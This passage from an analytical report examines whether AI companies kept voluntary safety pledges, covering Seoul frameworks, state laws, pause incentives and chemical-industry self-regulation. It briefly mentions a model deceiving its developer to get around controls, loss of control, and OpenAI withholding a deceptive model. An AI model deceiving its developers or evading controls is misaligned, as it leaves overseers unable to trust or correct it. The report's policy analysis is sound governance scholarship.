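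(Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among the companies with no points but credit with all three in their detailed table. It remains the worst-kept commitment on either figure.)

OpenAI may well have had an insider programme that it chose not to describe. The study measures what companies disclose, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to disclose anything. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, and companies often have good reason to keep their security measures private.

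The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They also could not tell which steps a company would have taken without the commitments.

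An average of 53% therefore means that a diligent outsider could confirm about half of what companies had promised, not that companies kept half their promises. Most of the rest is untested. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had met them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 made a promise that was easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, including nine that had made the White House commitments and newcomers such as Mistral, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported that these included Chinese companies. The additions brought the total to 20.

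The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Fewer than half of the original 16 companies met the deadline in full. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded them and found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had left at least part of the promise unfulfilled. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the tracker showed that six companies complied fully, four complied partially and six fell short.

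By December 2025, the number of signatories that had published a framework had risen to 12 of 20, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of those were among the original 16. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR did not count either, but a more lenient count could include both, for a total of 14.

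No full count from 2026 is available, but the Future of Life Institute rechecked some signatories that June. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, though Z.ai's chief executive had meanwhile signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. China does require a security assessment before a company releases a model to the public, but its rules mainly concern content and ordinary security, while the Seoul frameworks are supposed to deal with catastrophes.

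Publishing a document takes a company very little effort, so the 12 that did it have not shown that they would keep a harder promise. The failures are more informative, because eight companies signed an international pledge to write a policy on terms they could choose themselves, and then did not write one. Six of them had more than a year and a half to do it, and the other two had about ten months.

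### Has anyone tested the promise not to build?

The second promise would be expensive to keep, and many signatories never wrote it into their frameworks. METR counted nine companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release and eight whose frameworks set conditions for halting its development. Only six companies are in both groups: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So by December 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had a policy for halting both release and development.

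In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that four of those six companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul sentence makes no exception for competitors, so what Anthropic signed in 2024 is hard to reconcile with its current policy, under which it would delay a model only if its rivals were far behind or demonstrably careful. The institute still listed all four companies as signatories.

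No signatory is known to have declared that a model's risks exceeded its threshold and that it could not reduce them. OpenAI came closest when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it said that the model had missed its standard for release, not that it could not contain the model's dangers.

The promise is untested and may remain so for the same reason as OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. Each company picks its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds. Without numbers, an outsider would find it very hard to prove that a company had crossed a threshold.

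### Where the scorers disagree

The *AI Safety Index* covers much more than the Seoul promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, Meta with a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with a D- each. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI received failing grades.

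The institute has a stake in the subject, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. One of the graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. But readers can check the graders' reasoning, because the institute published the evidence they used.

OpenAI led Wang and colleagues' White House study by one question, but the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project both ranked Anthropic first. Meta tied for fifth among 16 companies in that study, with 67%, but missed part of the Seoul promise two months later and got a D+ in 2026. Some of these differences reflect the passage of time, and most of the rest reflect what each scorer measured. Meta publishes a good deal, which helped it in the White House study, which measured disclosure. The institute's graders also considered how Meta treats employees who speak up, and marked it down for enforcing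 an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

Two of the scorers' readings of xAI's policy are harder to reconcile. METR includes xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR recorded whether the policy contained such a condition, while the reviewers judged whether it would make any difference. The reviewers' question matters more for follow-through, but it leaves more room for opinion.

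A company can get good marks even when it has just broken a promise. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, four months after removing its promise to pause. The same index recommended that it restore the promise, and one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, and Anthropic's was still the most detailed, so the grade is defensible, but it measures the quality of the policy rather than whether the company kept to it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also graded policies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessing the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria for managing risk.

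A newer tracker tests how companies' models behave when acting on their own, rather than assessing the companies' policies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences, with open-weight models (those anyone can download) doing worst. These tests are better evidence about danger than any policy document, but they don't show whether a company kept its promises, since it could break every one and still have a well-behaved model.

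### When a state requires the framework

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the July index suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. California and New York had already passed partial replacements, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both draw on the frameworks that Anthropic and others had written voluntarily.

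| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m | $3m for repeat violations |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to "implement" and "comply with" it. A company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty, whereas under the Seoul pledges it risked only embarrassment. The law also covers some things companies had not promised. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and California now requires it to do so for the worst ones.

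The companies still write the frameworks, however, and can weaken them. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, so breaking a promise in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law. A company has some reason to keep its boldest promises out of the document a state can enforce.

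The penalties are small too. OpenAI probably spent at least $4m on computing just to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, four times the maximum penalty under SB 53. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without injuries, but only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody physically, so it may not qualify, even though it led OpenAI to stop training.

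### The models Anthropic had to withdraw

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The government was worried about what the models could do in cyberattacks, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

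The withdrawal took a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days. No ethics board or release committee is known to have withdrawn a model already on sale. But the government acted on national security grounds, not to enforce a promise, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered adequate. The episode shows that a government can stop a model quickly, but not whether companies keep their promises.

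It also didn't give companies a rule to follow next time. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, also at the government's request, then launched the model publicly on 9 July. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Although the government could enforce its decisions, outsiders could not read the criteria for them the way they can read the trigger in a voluntary framework, which nobody can enforce.

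Congress may write the criteria into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. None of the three had passed by early December.

### The White House Accord

The newest industry-wide pledge, again voluntary, is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a White House task force held its first meeting in October, when it commissioned a report on AI risks and told one official to set up a system for reporting incidents.

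On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These terms are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. Some companies will also have to do more than others to meet them. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams and outside evaluators. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whose Grok models SpaceX now develops, so forming one would be a real change.

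As of 5 December 2026, the Accord is untested, and its first deadline is 26 days away. Hiring an auditor costs little, so meeting the deadline will prove little until a company's auditor objects to something valuable. The auditors' independence is also in doubt if the companies choose and pay them, a concern the institute's reviewers had already raised about outside testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may only be able to check each company against its own rules.

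## What predicted whether a promise lasted

The White House Accord brings the total to 34 promises and bodies. The table groups them by outcome, and its last column gives the time until the first major change, which sometimes strengthened the promise or body.

| Promise or body | Who could enforce it | Costly test | Outcome | First major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board, 2020 | A trust holding money Meta cannot take back | Unwelcome rulings, public criticism | Kept | Over 5 years: budget cut |
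| GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | Nobody outside OpenAI | None that cost revenue | Ended on its own terms | 3 months: staged plan added |
| Four pauses in training or internal work by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody outside the companies | Delays of days to weeks | Ended on their own terms, apart from some Anthropic environments | None before they ended |
| Amazon's police face recognition halt, 2020 | Nobody outside Amazon | Police custom, amount unknown | Revised | 11 months: end date removed |
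| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2023 | Anthropic's directors | A riskier model in May 2025 | Revised | 20 months: narrower security terms |
| Microsoft's Aether committee, 2016 | Microsoft's leadership | None established | Revised | About 3 years: reviews moved elsewhere |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | OpenAI's management | None established | Revised | Reorganised in summer 2026 |
| Google's ATEAC, 2019 | Nobody | Staff revolt | Abandoned | 9 days |
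| OpenAI's 20% of computing for Superalignment, 2023 | Nobody | Competing demand for chips | Abandoned | 10 months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic's directors | None that required a pause | Abandoned after 29 months | 13 months: wider exception |
| DeepMind Health's review panel, 2016 | Nobody | Transfer to Google | Abandoned | 2 years 9 months |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018 | Nobody | School drone | Abandoned | 4 years 2 months |
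| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Google's management | Military demand | Abandoned | 6 years 8 months |
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | DeepMind, by private contract | Talks on independence | Abandoned; AGI clause untested | Unknown, but by 2021 |
| Axon's face matching promise, 2019 | Nobody | Police demand | Narrow wording still in force | Over 6 years: Edmonton trial |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | Few established | About half confirmed | None to the common text |
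| Seoul promise to publish a framework, 2024 | Nobody | None | 12 of 20 published by December 2025 | 9 months: missed deadlines |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining, 2026 | Nobody | Under way | Unfinished | None yet |
| Microsoft's sensitive-use review, 2017 | Microsoft's leadership | None established | Untested | About 2 years: new office |
| OpenAI's Charter clause, 2018 | Two attorneys general, in part | None established | Untested | None to the text in 8 years |
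| IBM's face recognition exit, 2020 | Nobody | None established | Untested | None to the text; disputed contract after 3 years |
| Microsoft's police ban, 2020 | Nobody | None established | Untested | About 5 years: narrower text |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, by 2022 | The two companies | Bing test in India | Bypassed, then untested | Unknown |
| Axon's drone pause, 2022 | Nobody | None by September 2023 | Untested | None known |
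| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, 2023 | OpenAI's management | None established | Untested | By 2025: directors oversee it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 | California's attorney general | Two delays, cost unknown | Untested | 4 months: gained a veto |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | The laboratory's executives | None established | Untested | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through their votes | None known | Untested | April 2026: more power |
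| Anthropic's conditional delays, 2026 | Anthropic's directors | None known | Untested | None of substance |
| Seoul promise not to build, 2024 | Nobody | None established | Untested | By July 2026: four companies weakened their own versions |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Nobody | None yet | Untested | None yet |

Only 17 of the 34 promises have a firm verdict other than "untested". One was kept, five ended on their own terms, four were revised and seven were abandoned. All five that ended on their own terms did so within nine months. Of the six abandoned promises with known dates, three lasted less than two and a half years, but Google's weapons pledge lasted almost seven. A promise that has held for two years may therefore still be abandoned.

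### Law and locked-in money

The best evidence that legal power helps a promise last is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose veto an attorney general can defend in court. But DeepMind's founders reportedly had a binding agreement too, and the outside members of their board still disappeared from public view.

The difference may be who has the right to enforce the promise. DeepMind would have had to sue its own owner, whereas an attorney general does not depend on OpenAI for money. Even when a contract binds a company to its board's decisions, the board cannot physically make the company comply, although a company that ignores the contract faces liability for breach (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*).

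Money that the company cannot withdraw probably helped Meta's Oversight Board survive. DeepMind's health panel also had a budget, but that ended with the panel. Aether, however, has probably existed for ten years without an endowment. Meta's board is the only body in the table with irrevocable funding, so nobody can separate the effect of that funding from the effects of the board's other unusual features. The funding also doesn't make the board wholly separate from Meta, which appoints the trustees who manage the money.

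### Triggers, end dates and cost

Safety frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, which pair a trigger with a response. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 under such a commitment, a published rule that specified when to act. But Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise even though it had one of the most detailed triggers in the table.

A precise trigger helps outsiders notice a broken promise, but the company can easily make the trigger vaguer first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research. It later removed the figure and the dates, and referred only to "historical rates".

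Promises with end dates have a better record. The 2026 pauses were short, and the companies finished them. Amazon removed its end date, but it did so to extend its halt.

The police face recognition halts lasted a long time because they affected only a sideline and so cost the companies little. Cost does not explain every case, however. ATEAC cost Google almost nothing and lasted nine days. Eight signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published a qualifying framework by December 2025, although writing one takes little money. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was a version of its main product. Cost is still the most useful of the six explanations for reading the table, because it accounts for so many of the "untested" verdicts.

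### Rivals, staff and the public

Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and Google did the same when it deleted its weapons pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more generally that voluntary commitments tend to erode because rivals can undercut companies that spend money on safety. But no rival forced Axon to announce a drone for schools, and OpenAI paused training in September 2026 although neither Google DeepMind nor SpaceX is known to have done so.

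Pressure from staff and the public has both strengthened ethics boards and ended them. Axon stopped its drone project after nine members of its ethics board resigned, though the board's earlier vote had not stopped it. At Google, a staff petition against one member led the company to dissolve an ethics board. Such pressure is strong for only a week or two, so it is better at forcing a company to announce something than at holding it to the announcement five years later. In 2024, for example, Google kept its military contracts after nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked it to end them.

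None of the six explanations fits every case. Pressure from rivals deserves a closer look because it applies even to a company that sincerely wants to pause.

### Why six weeks is easier than twelve

It is much easier for a company to promise a pause than to carry it out when the time comes, so others have reason to doubt the promise unless somebody can enforce it. Economists call this a commitment problem.

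Suppose a company is eight weeks ahead of its only rival, meaning the rival needs eight weeks of normal work to reach the company's present position. If the company pauses for *a* weeks and the rival for *b* weeks, the company's lead becomes 8 − *a* + *b* weeks.

| Length of the company's pause | If the rival continues | If the rival pauses for as long |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2 weeks ahead | 8 weeks ahead |
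| Twelve weeks | 4 weeks behind | 8 weeks ahead |

The company can pause for six weeks and stay ahead whatever the rival does. If it pauses for twelve weeks, whether it stays ahead depends on the rival. An open-ended pause puts no limit on how far the company could fall behind. If the rival keeps working, the company loses its lead in week eight and falls further behind every week after that, so it has more and more reason to restart. The rival can work this out too. If it expects the company to give up around week eight, it has little reason to join the pause, which makes the company more likely to give up.

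If both companies pause, the length of the pause doesn't affect which one is ahead, but each has a reason to cheat. A rival eight weeks behind that secretly worked through a twelve-week pause would end it four weeks ahead.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the example, a pause stops all progress, which none of the 2026 pauses did. If the company kept progressing at half speed, a twelve-week pause would set it back only six weeks, and it would still be two weeks ahead.

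The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries in which the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. As it closes the gap it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Subtraction would give six months, which overstates the danger of the pause.

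But Gan's result reverses when the two sides are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader closes the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. Computing power grows all the time, so this follower has more of it than the leader had when it covered the same ground. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like this second pair. (Over eight weeks the effect would be smaller, and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to measure real countries.)

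The example leaves out the risk of disaster, which is the reason for pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that risk to a model of two profit-seeking firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, even without a government telling them to. At risk levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

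This gives some support to Amodei's view that more outside access makes pacing easier. It also suggests why companies that disagree about the danger will disagree about pausing, even if they are equally honest. Whether a company is ahead or behind matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competing states, notes that a frontrunner can pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

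An agreement between rivals would solve the problem only if its terms covered speed. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an agreement with no penalties and no limit on research does not slow the race. Full openness does slow it, because no laboratory could gain a lead by hurrying if they all published their discoveries immediately.

Competition law is another obstacle. Under one proposal, each laboratory would sign a separate agreement with the same auditor and pause certain work if any laboratory's model failed the auditor's tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that this could count as rivals agreeing to restrict output. A pause required by law would not break competition law.

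Even a lawful, verified agreement may not last forever. In Gan's main example, two countries have good reason to keep a mutual pause for 18.9 months. After that, growing computing power would let a country that cheated catch up too quickly, and deterring cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months.

The table fits the argument about length, since companies finished their short pauses and Anthropic dropped its open-ended promise. But short promises may also last more often because they have less time to fail. If every promise had a 2% chance of collapsing each month, a one-month pause would survive 98% of the time and a five-year promise only about 30% of the time, even if they were equally well designed.

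### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries tried self-regulation long before AI companies did, and some left much better data. American chemical companies began a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

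*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. It then compared each plant's emissions with what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

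Dirtier firms were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparisons they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had used membership as cover. The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better, because the difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past. That comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a company could have kept its promise to improve without any help from the programme.

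King and Lenox contrasted this with the nuclear power industry, whose own safety body was backed by a government regulator. The safety body twice passed its assessments of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants and found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 a year per 100 plants. Both methods showed a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

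Companies may have less self-interest in keeping promises that mainly protect outsiders. This might explain why the same programme could prevent accidents but fail to reduce pollution, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. This explanation is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's decision to withhold a deceptive model, which also protected its business.

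Outside checks do not always improve companies' conduct. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says successful programmes combine third-party checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and with forums for changing the rules. The auditors required by the White House Accord will provide the checks, but not necessarily the pressure or the forums.

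Regulators seem to matter even when they are not enforcing the promise. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a promise to regulate themselves if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law. If AI companies behave similarly, outsiders should learn more from a company's past conduct than from the wording of a new pledge, and close inspection should work better than a threat that produces a hurried promise.

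A programme can also benefit its members without changing what they do. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others in the industry after Responsible Care began. Joint pledges might similarly protect AI companies from each other's scandals, which would give them a reason to keep a pledge in place whether or not it made anyone safer.

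### Do better-designed boards last?

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making (including whether its decisions bind the company), and resources. Four boards in the table differ widely on these choices.

| | ATEAC | Axon's board | Aether | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Advise on AI in general | Advise on products before launch | Advise leadership | Rule on posts, advise on policy |
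| Structure | Outsiders Google appointed | Outsiders Axon first appointed | Employees | Separate company owned by a trust |
| Members | 8 | 11 in 2019 | 20 | 22 |
| Binding decisions | No | No | No | Yes, on posts |
| Resources | Unpaid | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting | Staff time | About $20m a year by 2023 |

The Oversight Board has the most of the features that Schuett and colleagues associate with power and independence, and it has lasted. Aether has also lasted, though it has almost none of them. Schuett and colleagues warn that management can disband an internal board at any time, but the internal bodies at Microsoft and Google have outlived the external boards at Google and Axon, perhaps because companies tolerate a body they control.

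The mismatch arises partly because Schuett and colleagues ask which boards would reduce risk, not which would survive. They expect many companies to resist a board with binding powers. Candelon and colleagues want a review board to have a veto over every AI project and a duty to state publicly whether the company followed its advice. No board in the table has both.

Membership explains ATEAC's collapse better than the other choices do. Schuett and colleagues recommend having a separate committee choose the first members, as Meta did. But careful selection would not have saved Axon's board, whose members did what Axon had asked and resigned when the company stopped listening to them. Size is also a poor guide. The two larger boards survived, but their companies also gave them more to do.

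### Telling learning from escape

Companies often have good reasons to change a promise. They write safety rules for models that do not exist yet, and some of those rules turn out to be useless. Critics who treat every change as a betrayal give companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises.

A promise is supposed to bind a company when it would rather do something else. If the company can change the promise at that moment, the promise only describes what the company already wanted to do. Employees may have joined, and governments may have held back from making laws, because they relied on a restriction that didn't exist.

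Relaxing a promise is sensible if the company has learned that the danger was smaller than it feared. If it has learned only that the promise was expensive to keep, or that rivals had not followed, a change may still be justified. But such promises are meant to hold in exactly those circumstances, unless the company said at the start that it would only act together with others.

Outsiders often cannot see enough to judge whether a company has adapted a commitment or weakened it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the two are difficult to distinguish without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings, Zhu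 found that someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn what had changed and in which direction.

Only Zhu and several versions of Anthropic's Claude coded the changes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zhu does not claim that companies hid anything on purpose, since the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe what they have added.

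The questions that GPT-2 raised apply here too: whether the company changed the rule well before it became hard to keep, published evidence about the danger, and needed an outsider's approval. Two more signs would help to separate learning from escape:

- Completeness: the company marks every change in the text, including those that weaken a commitment.
- Transition: the old rule still applies to any model the company is already testing.

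Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy gets a mixed result. It came before any model had forced a pause, but soon after it had become hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of the thresholds, and no outsider had to approve it. Anthropic's disclosure of the changes was also incomplete. The company published a marked-up text for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest. Of the 86 significant changes Zhu counted, the company's account left out 27 and covered another 31 only in general terms.

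Outsiders can check most of these five signs on the day of the change, without guessing at anyone's motives. The signs are not proof, because a company could satisfy all five and still be trying to get out of its promise, and an emergency might justify ignoring the last one.

### What 34 famous cases can support

The table is a poor basis for statistics. Six explanations that can each be present or absent produce 64 combinations, more than the 34 cases. The cases are also not independent, since 16 belong to OpenAI or Anthropic and the same few executives made many of the decisions. Some verdicts could reasonably be different. If Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause counted as revised, there would be more revised promises than abandoned ones.

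The evidence is also skewed toward well-known cases, because quiet successes and unannounced lapses seldom enter the public record. The most recent promises have had little time to fail, so results for 2026 may turn out worse than they now look.

A single case can still disprove a general rule, no matter how it was chosen. If the one anonymous account of DeepMind's contract is right, it shows that a binding agreement does not guarantee that a board will last. Axon's drone shows that a company can break a promise without pressure from a rival. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a company will sometimes hold back its main product when nobody outside can force it to. The table does not show how often any of these things happens.

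To find out what predicts whether a promise lasts, researchers would have to list every promise made in a given year, before anyone knew which would fail, and follow them all. Zhu's collection of frameworks comes closest, because it covers all 12 companies that published one after the Seoul summit, not just those that made the news. But it records only what the companies wrote, not what they did.
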